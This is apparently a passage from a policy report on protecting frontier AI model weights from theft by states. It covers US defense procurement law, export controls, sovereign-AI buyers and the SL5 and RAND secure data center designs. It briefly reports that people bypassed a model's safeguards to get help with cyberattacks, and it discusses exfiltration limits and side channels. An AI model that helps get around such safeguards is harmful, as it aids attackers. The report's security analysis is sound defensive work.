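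The delay that ruined the VAX kernel is a serious danger for AI too, though it might take a different form. Digital tied its kernel to a particular computer, which became obsolete. An AI laboratory would be securing the data center and the software that serves its models, and it could move each new model into them without starting again. But the chips also change every year or two, and the VAX kernel was canceled nine years after it was conceived. A security design that depended on one generation of chips would be out of date long before a project of that length ended.

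## What government buyers of frontier models now require

The US government has become a major user of frontier models in little more than a year. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each reportedly capped at $200 million. The full security terms do not appear to be public, and a classified annex could contain further requirements. But the Pentagon's priorities are fairly clear from how it uses the models and from new laws and presidential orders.

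### Speed and the newest models

The Pentagon gives its staff access to frontier models mainly through GenAI.mil, an internal platform. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), the platform had 1.7 million active users by August 2026, more than 42% of the defense workforce, and they had built 100,000 custom agents and processed about 11 million documents. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, directs defense strategy at Google Public Sector, which helped build the platform, so he has a reason to present it as a success.

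The Pentagon had the platform running 54 days after the order to launch it, while the NSA's LOCK project took seven years to reach its first operational use. Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to the Pentagon and the public on the same day, May 19, 2026. Marcuse calls this unprecedented and thinks government customers will soon expect it.

A customer that wants each new model on its release date can't also ask for a year-long evaluation of it, but could require the developer to secure the data center in advance. Marcuse's essay gives no sign that the Pentagon has asked for this. He mentions a "prudent security layer", but it would protect the agency's own use of the models.

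He also wants the Pentagon to rely less on data centers that serve only the government. He argues that the Pentagon needs far more AI computing than those centers can supply, so it should find secure ways to use ordinary commercial infrastructure. Google sells that infrastructure and would gain from the change.

The proposal could still help protect the weights. If military work ran on the same machines as everyone else's, the Pentagon's own secrets would be at risk there, giving it a reason to demand better security for a copy of the weights that commercial customers also use. But the State Department had secrets in Microsoft's email service and still did not get adequate security, so shared infrastructure might expose the Pentagon's data as well as the weights.

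### Why securing one copy is not enough

For now, agencies often use a model in an enclave, while the developer keeps other copies for its commercial customers.

Suppose a model exists in several copies, and copy *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that every copy survives is the product of the separate chances of survival. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is therefore:

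*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

With an invented chance of 1% for a government enclave and 10% for the commercial copy, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Invented case | Each enclave | Commercial copy | At least one copy stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | – | 10% | 10.0% |
| One enclave | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| One enclave, twice as secure | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
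| One enclave, commercial copy twice as secure | 1% | 5% | 6.0% |
| One enclave, commercial copy equally secure | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Ten enclaves | 1% | 10% | 18.6% |

However much the agency spends on its enclave, it can't get the total risk of theft below 10%, which is the risk to the commercial copy alone. Halving the risk to the commercial copy reduces the total 11 times as much as halving the risk to the enclave. The agency's own copy also slightly raises the chance that someone steals the model, and ten agencies with separate enclaves would raise it a good deal.

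The two thefts are probably not independent, because one flaw in shared software or one dishonest engineer could expose both copies. With a single enclave this hardly matters, because the total chance of theft must be between 10%, the larger of the two chances, and 11%, their sum. The thief's ability to choose where to attack is a bigger problem. If a state needs only one copy, better security at the enclave may lead it to put more effort into the commercial servers, which would raise the 10%.

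The calculation also covers only a model that the government already has. Security at the enclave cannot protect the unreleased models on a developer's training systems.

### Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 is the closest Congress has come to making weight security a condition of sale. The annual act, which sets Pentagon policy, became law on December 18, 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it.

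The framework has to address insider threats, supply chains, tampering, and the theft of AI systems or data. The security it requires must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. The Pentagon has to give priority to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are likely to want most. The strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command and classified information.

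This requires much more than the SOC 2 audits that most businesses accept. It still doesn't require SL5, because it compares the developer's security with that of national security systems and doesn't name an attacker the developer must be able to stop. Edward Snowden took documents from NSA systems, so a developer could match the protection of some national security systems and still be vulnerable to an insider.

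It is less clear whether Section 1513 covers the developer's original weights. The argument that it does rests on the framework's definition of covered systems, which includes "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying a system that the Pentagon acquires. The definition lists source code, model weights, training data and details of the algorithms. Developers normally keep the code and training data on their own machines and never deliver them to a customer, so on this reading Congress must have meant the framework to cover more than the government's copy. The definition would also cover the weights on the commercial servers if they are the same weights that the Pentagon acquired.

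A developer that wanted to limit its costs could reasonably argue for a narrower reading. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from using AI. The contract rules must be "narrowly tailored", as far as practicable, to the particular technology that a contractor develops, deploys, stores or hosts. The developer could supply a separate government version and claim that its commercial servers are unrelated to the contract. The definition also doesn't cover a model in training until the Pentagon acquires it, although it might already cover some of the code used to train the model.

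The Pentagon could settle much of this when it writes the rules, but the law gives it reasons to be lenient. It must weigh the benefits of added security against any slowdown in AI development. It must also build on existing standards where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its program for checking contractors' security. The law calls for the Pentagon to identify "funding mechanisms" but doesn't specify whether the government or the developer should pay.

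Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due by June 16, 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that this deadline had passed. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework since then.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight unless Congress insists. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Lawfare, a national security publication, was more hopeful about cybersecurity, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes AI that the military employs securely. But employing a model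 securely mostly concerns the Pentagon's own systems, so the Pentagon could do it well while the weights on the developer's servers remained easy to steal.

Other parts of the 2026 act apply more clearly to the Pentagon's own systems. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. Section 1533 calls for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses, including whether they meet the government's usual security requirements for cloud services. The assessment method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to apply it to its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this is too slow when developers release new frontier models many times a year.

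### What Congress might add

The next defense act may not go any further on protecting model weights. A summary of the cyber subcommittee's proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists no successor to Section 1513. The proposals include a provision on autonomous weapons, a program for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon, and a framework for approving and deploying new models quickly.

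The full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October 2026, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, but the bill was still not final on December 1. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a late push for stricter limits on exports of AI chips to China. Section 1513 has no successor, but it remains law unless Congress changes it.

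A separate bill would do more to reveal thefts. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on June 2, which referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also have to report credible evidence of attempted theft and attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access through employees.

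The duty would apply to any model the company develops or hosts, including the commercial copy and models the company has never sold. The Pentagon would pass the reports to the NSA's AI security center and Cyber Command, among others, and notify the armed services committees within seven days. It would also have to add the reporting clause to existing contracts.

The reporting rule would give at least one customer information that OpenAI's standard security annex doesn't promise to anyone. A developer that had to report a theft to the Pentagon might also take more care to prevent one. But the rule doesn't set a minimum level of security, and a company can't report a theft it doesn't notice.

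### The June 2026 order and memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on the same day that Gillibrand introduced her bill. The order includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but most of its specific instructions concern other matters, such as defending the government's own networks and finding flaws in widely used software.

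The order addresses the security of frontier models in one place, where it protects developers against risks from government access to their models. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The access must include suitable cybersecurity, confidentiality and insider-risk protections. These protect information about the model if the developer provides access over the internet, or the government's copy of the weights if the developer hands them over. The order does not require developers to secure their own copies, and its section on frontier models may not be used to create a mandatory license.

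It is hard to know how this works in practice. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear even which models it covered.

Three days after the order, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to the heads of the departments and agencies responsible for defense, intelligence and law enforcement. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to protect frontier models, and the data centers that run them, against foreign adversaries. This directive seems to cover the developers' own facilities, unlike most of what the government has specified.

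An instruction to agencies doesn't by itself make a developer change anything, because it isn't a condition of purchase. It may still be useful, because Gekker and colleagues concluded that private companies can't reach SL5 without help from national security agencies. A warning from American intelligence that a foreign service has recruited a particular engineer might protect the weights better than another contract clause. The instruction's value will depend on how much staff and money the agencies devote to carrying it out.

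The memorandum's contract requirements are more likely to concern control over the systems the government uses. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the government to turn the memorandum's main principles into contract terms. One of these principles is assurance. Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, summarizes it as including a guarantee that no vendor or adversary can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.

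Besides preventing tampering, the guarantee is meant to stop the vendor from switching the model off. An agency can most surely prevent that by running the model on machines the vendor doesn't control, which requires a separate copy of the weights. The memorandum apparently also allows a contractual promise, which would avoid the extra copy. If agencies choose separate copies, the guarantee could increase the number of places from which someone can steal the weights.

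The memorandum also required the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to review their purchasing within 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the aim was rapid access to the most advanced models from several vendors. Buying from several vendors protects an agency if one of them fails or withdraws, but it also makes the agency depend on the security of several companies.

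### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which broke out in February 2026, shows most clearly what the Pentagon will fight for. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

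A federal court later issued an injunction against the designation, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The litigation was still going on in early July, with rulings expected in late summer or fall, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms. Meanwhile, the government had proposed contract terms that would give it similar freedom with every AI tool it buys, but these had not yet taken effect.

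The dispute was over who decides how the military may use a model. Public accounts of it do not mention the security of model weights. The two sides may have discussed security in private, but nothing suggests that it caused the breakdown.

The Pentagon was prepared to give up one of the strongest models available because it disliked the supplier's terms, but it is not publicly known to have threatened to do so over weight security.

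The dispute also shows that a developer can refuse a government buyer's terms. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is 27 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. A company in that position could also turn down an expensive security requirement, though this would probably be harder to defend in public. Fewer people would sympathize with a company that won't protect its technology from foreign spies than with one that won't help with mass surveillance.

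### How much the government pays

Spending the full $200 million with Anthropic in a single year would give the company about 0.3% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The four ceilings total $800 million, about half of the $1.55 billion that the developer in the invented security program needed from customers each year. The Pentagon is paying to use the models, so only a fraction of its money could go toward protecting them.

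The ceilings don't cover all government spending on models. Agencies can also get models through cloud companies and other software suppliers, and GenAI.mil has spread quickly since the agreements were signed. There seems to be no public figure for how much of this money reaches the developers, but even five times the ceiling would be only about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue.

The government could afford to pay far more. The administration's fiscal 2027 defense budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and about 30 times the yearly shortfall in the example. But it is only a request, and it depends on a special budget bill that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated".

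Spending on government-owned infrastructure would also mainly add to the government's own capacity. In the calculation with two copies, it might reduce the enclave's 1% to almost nothing and leave the commercial copy's 10% unchanged. That would change if developers trained or served their commercial models in the government's facilities, which would be very different from their current arrangements.

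### Do governments care more about catastrophe?

Gertz and Kilcrease, in their CNAS paper on who will make money on AI, claim that governments internalize more catastrophic risk than other customers do, meaning that they count more of the harm from a disaster as their own loss. This is plausible, because a government would have to restore order, defend the country and answer to voters after a major attack with a stolen model.

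The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026 support the claim, because no ordinary customer would have wanted so much disruption to reduce a risk to other people. After reports that people could bypass the new model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it. Mondaq's commentary describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

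But the Commerce Department was acting as a regulator, and the offices that buy models have different incentives. The office that runs GenAI.mil gets credit for attracting users and offering the latest models. If a theft from a developer's commercial servers led to a cyberattack two years later, other agencies would have to deal with it. The externality that keeps businesses from paying for weight security can therefore exist inside a government too. Section 1513 could partly correct this, because it directs the Pentagon to base its requirements on the national security risk of the model being stolen.

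Even an agency that considered every consequence might not ask for SL5, because it might share Brundage's concern that delay could make American companies lose their lead over China. Hegseth's memo and Section 1513's instruction to weigh delay both reflect that concern. A government can take catastrophic risk more seriously than any business does and still prefer a fast developer with mediocre security to a slow one with excellent security. That preference would be a mistake if a theft would reduce the country's lead more than the delay would, but the public documents contain no estimate of either effect.

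## What sovereign-AI buyers want protected

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to control its own AI infrastructure or models. Most governments that want a frontier model must get it from a supplier that answers to another government, usually the American one. They may want to keep their citizens' data in the country, get a service that no foreign government can cut off, or control the model themselves. They may also want the weights to stay secret, which is a separate goal and the only one of the four that clearly requires security against theft by a state.

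| What the buyer wants | What would provide it | Is state-proof security for the weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Data kept in the country | Local storage and processing | No, though local processing may add a copy of the weights |
| Service that a foreign government can't cut off | Weights and chips in the buyer's hands, or several suppliers | No, if the model is open-weight |
| Local control of the model | The ability to inspect, change and run it | Only for a version that contains the buyer's own secrets |
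| Secrecy of the weights | Protection against other states' spies | Yes |

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate what a country without a frontier developer could realistically buy. Machines under its own control for running models would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, staff to test and operate models would cost tens of millions a year, and legal control over data would be cheap. Each purchase addresses a risk, such as losing access to a foreign model or exposing sensitive data to foreigners, but none of these risks is theft of weights. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are academics at the University of Surrey, are recommending these purchases rather than reporting what governments have negotiated.

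### The loss of Fable 5

The fear of losing access became much more concrete in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense. The order arrived on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from access, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

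The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders can't easily check the government's account because the department did not publish its letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

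American allies got no exemption at first. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic rather than the platforms. A data center in Paris would not have helped a French ministry if Anthropic still controlled the model running there. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers usually had no contractual remedy, and that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

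The government began to relent on June 26, first restoring Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington might restore access to some customers sooner than others, and might ask for something in return.

CEPA, a think tank, argued that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that open-weight models appeal to them because no country can suddenly ban their use. Any such shift was too small to stop Anthropic's total revenue from growing 47% in the following quarter. But governments plan further ahead than most businesses. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with Washington for decades.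 Governments will therefore pay a great deal for a service that nobody else can switch off.

The order had little to do with the theft of weights. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* relayed a single-source report that officials were partly worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Even if the report is true, better protection for the weights would not have stopped distillation.

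### What national programs are buying

The largest programs have budgets that could easily cover strong security. Woodward and Rogoyski describe four of them:

| Program | Reported or planned spending | Models | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Falcon, an open-weight family | American chips and export conditions |
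| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | More than $100 billion, for 2,200 megawatts of data centers | Arabic-language models | American rules on technology |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million for domestic firms | An open-weight national model, due in late 2026 | Access to American frontier models |
| European Union (InvestAI) | A target of €200 billion, including four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | None named | Imported chips |

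The Emirati and British models are open-weight, so there are no secret weights to steal. Woodward and Rogoyski don't name any closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) running at these governments' sites. The UAE has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus, which could easily host closed American models as well. The campus's security would then matter a great deal to their developers.

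In return for that agreement, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The limits may make theft a little harder by keeping Chinese equipment and staff away from the machines. But the United States demanded them, and none of the terms Woodward and Rogoyski report sets a level of protection for model weights.

Britain's program is much smaller. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that will train the national model, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government is paying for domestic computing, skilled people, and an institute that tests other countries' models, none of which would have kept Fable 5 running in Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government doesn't claim to be buying a frontier model.

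Mistral, France's best-known developer, publishes the weights of many of its models, and its chief executive confirmed the leak of one in January 2024. The leak evidently didn't put investors off, since the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in the company in September 2025. Grogan (2026) reports the investment in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* and attributes Mistral's European backing to worries about dependence on closed models.

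Grogan also reports that the German company Aleph Alpha designed its models to keep data in the country and to let European government clients audit the weights, because those clients demanded both. Audits give more people access to the weights, which makes them slightly harder to keep secret.

For now, the governments most interested in sovereignty mostly have no frontier weights of their own to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of sovereign-AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that did train its own closed frontier model would have the same reason to protect it as Anthropic has to protect Claude.

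### Do national-security users need open weights?

Grogan argues that defense and intelligence agencies need open-weight models. If so, the most security-conscious customers would have no reason to pay for keeping a developer's weights secret.

Grogan argues that an agency using a closed model depends on the vendor's usage policy, finances and staff, many of whom can't get security clearances. The vendor can change or withdraw the model, perhaps in the middle of an operation. An agency that has the weights can run them on isolated machines, check the model's behavior and train it further on classified data. Grogan also claims that open models now match closed ones for most tasks, so the agency would give up little. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight gpt-oss models, which an agency can use without any relationship with OpenAI.

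This is a good argument for having a copy of the weights, but not for giving everyone else one. An agency could keep a private copy of a closed model under a contract that prevents the developer from withdrawing it. That would remove most of the developer's power and keep the model away from the agency's adversaries. Grogan treats the US government's demand for irrevocable rights to use AI systems as a demand for open weights in all but name, but a government can have such rights to a closed model.

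Governments also keep choosing closed models. By Grogan's own account, Claude was available in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions by November 2024. It was also part of Maven, a Pentagon system that suggested and ranked targets during the American campaign in Iran. In February 2026, six months after releasing gpt-oss as a free download, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that kept its safety systems in place. Grogan sees such arrangements as part of a transition. But under the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, agencies are to adapt "commercial or open-source" models, so official policy still allows both.

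One reason may be that the best closed models are still better at some of the work these agencies do. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Cyber test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 | 20 on average |
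| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. But an intelligence agency might well get a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5.

Like the bank with its own fraud-detection model, an agency that trains an open model on classified reports would end up with secret weights. It would want protection against the most capable states and could afford it. But it would be protecting its own version on its own classified network, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to secure anything.

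Open weights do not fully protect against losing access either. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep downloaded copies and enough machines to run them. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips.

### Who holds the key

Suppose a European ministry wants to run Claude on machines that the US government can't switch off. Anthropic would worry that the ministry, or a spy on its staff, would copy the weights. Anthropic could use confidential computing, so that only approved chips would receive the key to decrypt the weights.

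Requiring the chips to get a new key from Anthropic every month protects the model from theft, but it also gives Anthropic the off switch that the ministry is trying to get rid of. Anthropic can stop the model by refusing to send a key, and the Commerce Department can order it to refuse. If the ministry has a permanent key instead, nobody can stop the model, but the ministry can copy it.

A permanent key sealed inside the chips might satisfy both sides. The model would keep running without Anthropic's permission, and the ministry couldn't extract the weights. But the chips would have to resist tampering by a government that owns the building and can take as long as it likes to dismantle them, which is close to the hardest problem in SL5. The ministry would have no reason to pay for this protection, since it would mainly be protection against the ministry itself. Anthropic might make it a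 condition of sale and include the cost in the price. Even then, the ministry would have a fixed version of Claude that newer models would overtake within months.

Monitoring would raise a similar conflict. Anthropic would probably want cameras, inspectors and software that reports unusual activity at the site. The ministry could see these as a way for American intelligence to watch what it does with the model. A foreign buyer may fear the supplier's government as much as it fears a thief, and some of the measures that prevent theft would also give that government access.

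Agreements between governments could reduce the fear of a cutoff without creating another copy of the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, and exemptions for allies. Only Washington could give the most important of these assurances, because Anthropic can't promise to disobey an American order. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. Some allies would probably still want their own system, as Europe did when it built Galileo.

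### The cost of more copies

In an invented case, the copy at home has a 10% chance of theft each year and five foreign copies have a 3% chance each. By the formula for several copies, the chance that a thief gets at least one is:

1 − 0.90 × 0.97⁵ ≈ 22.7%

The five foreign copies together carry a 14.1% risk of theft, more than the copy at home, although each one is much safer. Halving the risk at home would reduce the total risk only to 18.4%, while halving it at all five foreign sites would reduce the total to 16.6%. If the thefts are not independent, the total could be anywhere between 10% and 25%.

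The first foreign copy alone raises the total annual risk of theft from 10% to 12.7%. In the earlier invented example, a theft cost $55.5 billion in all, so this copy would add about $1.5 billion a year in expected losses. Most of that would fall on people outside the country that wanted the copy. Its government would compare the benefit of a reliable service with the country's own share of the losses, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, and could easily decide to go ahead. Demand for sovereignty can therefore make frontier weights less secure, unless someone makes the buyer account for the added risk.

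### American conditions on AI hosted abroad

The US government is best placed to do this, and for a few months it had a general rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and models, nearly shut out countries under an arms embargo, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import.

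The framework also set minimum security obligations for "validated end users", companies that the Commerce Department approves in advance to receive controlled chips. These obligations were due to take effect on January 15, 2026, according to JD Supra (2025), but never did because the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025.

No general framework has replaced it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The Commerce Department can still use its older power to require licenses for exports, including advanced chips. It can also write to a single company about a particular product, as it did with Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June letter required a license for any export or transfer of the two models and treated access to them as subject to the department's control. HSF Kramer expects the department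 to send more such letters and warns that they make the requirements volatile.

The department could use this power to protect weights abroad by refusing a license for a badly guarded site, or by granting one only if the host met a stated security level. The June letter didn't do this, because it covered who could use the models, not how well anyone guarded them. Case-by-case decisions also give a host little guidance on what to build, and a data center designed without strong security is hard to upgrade later.

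The UAE's acceptance of limits on its dealings with China suggests that a government eager for American technology will agree to terms it wouldn't have chosen. It might then pay for weight security as a condition of getting that technology, much as defense contractors pay for vaults. But conditions on a site in Abu Dhabi would not protect the copies in the United States, and in the invented example those copies carry more than three times the risk of any single foreign copy.

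## How a government could create demand for state-proof frontier models

Export conditions can make copies abroad more secure, but a thief may do better to attack the copies in the United States. The US government could improve the protection of those copies by buying a secured service for its own staff, refusing to buy from companies that leave any copy poorly protected, paying for security research and buildings, or passing a law.

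| Instrument | Copies of the weights it reaches | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a secured service | The copy that serves the agency | The agency | The authority that accredits the site |
| Company-wide condition in contracts | Every copy the contract covers | The developer, which recovers what it can through prices | Government inspectors or outside evaluators |
| Funding research or facilities | Any copy that the developer protects with the results | Taxpayers | The agency that provides the money |
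| Law | Every copy within the law's scope, including models the developer never sells | The developer and its customers | A regulator who can impose penalties |

A contract or a law also needs a standard that an inspector can check. RAND (2024) described its five security levels as guidelines and advised against treating them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. Two documents from 2026 come closer to a standard that a government could require.

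### The SL5 standard

One is the SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force plans to add these to the controls the Pentagon already requires for Secret information. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of anything public, and up to $1 billion to spend over several years.

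The developer would put its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, smaller networks called Weight Enclaves would hold the weights. These belong to the developer, unlike the enclaves in which agencies run their own copies. The rules for them are strict:

- Each Weight Enclave stays within one building, and large transfers between buildings travel on encrypted disks.
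- Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so researchers can't write code on the spot.
- The rooms have shielding against leaking radio signals, and at least two cleared people must be present at all times.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if every other defense fails.

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. At 5 kilobits per second, a thief would need more than three years to send out a model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers), according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. Frontier models are probably much larger.

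A popular service needs a much wider channel, however. Suppose customers receive a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each. A thief who took over the whole channel could send out a two-terabyte file in under six days, but customers would notice because their answers would stop arriving. If the thief instead hid the stolen data in 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about 19 months, by which time the model would be old. So the limit could protect even a busy service, but only if the developer could detect a thief using much more than 1% of the traffic.

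Thiergart and colleagues don't allow such a service on the protected network, because they ban all connections to the internet. An agency could use the model only from rooms that met the same standard. They instead had in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research and whose best models are worth more to the company for its own use than for sale.

Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. Changing this would take years, because chip makers have to add such features before they finish a chip's design. The task force still aims to have SL5 ready as an option by 2028 or 2029, and wants laboratories to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

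Checking compliance is another weak point. A company's own security chief or site manager would certify that a building met the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A government buyer could solve this by accrediting the building. Its contract could also be worth more to a developer than the revenue, because the government could provide access to things private companies can't normally buy, such as the NSA's certified encryption devices and chips from the Pentagon's trusted suppliers. It might also help vet staff.

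### RAND's secure inference data center

The other document, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), sets out a design for an SL5 facility that only does inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Engineers would divide the center into strictly separated parts and connect them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. They would leave out every unnecessary feature and use mathematical proof to check the rules for passing data between the parts. LOCK's designers took a similar approach to their security-critical code.

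RAND believes that proven technology is enough to build such a center now. It recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so "proven" describes the technologies and not a finished center that has withstood a state. A year earlier, Sella Nevo wrote in his essay for IFP that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. RAND's design gives up some of that use for security, with limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter.

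RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because these limits would rule out many other uses. They might rule out some government uses as well. GenAI.mil's users are accustomed to getting the newest models and might not accept a system that rarely changes, though a small team that analyzes the same kind of intelligence every day might.

### Why a finished model is easier to protect

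A finished model exchanges little data with the outside world. The weights go in once, requests follow, and fairly short answers come out. Training, by contrast, needs new data, frequent code changes, and thousands of chips that exchange huge amounts of information. Under the draft SL5 standard, a developer might not be able to spread one training run over several sites, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange results once a day on disks. An attacker could also plant harmful material in the training data, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect it.

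Research ideas are even harder to protect. A thief can memorize a better training method or write it on a page, so limiting outgoing data doesn't stop the theft. RAND made a separate five-level scale for protecting such ideas and identified 44 ways to attack them. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. If the allegation is true, data center security would not have kept that room's conversations private.

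Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that developers use less than 40% of their computing power for inference. If that is right, a secure inference center would leave out most of a developer's computing, including the training of its next model.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies start with the models they use internally. Some of these are more capable than anything on sale, and others lack the usual safeguards because researchers need to test models without them. The essay recommends a minimum of roughly SL4 for the riskiest. SL4 is less than state-proof, but it would protect models that no customer uses and that buying a finished service would not cover.

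### Buying a secured service

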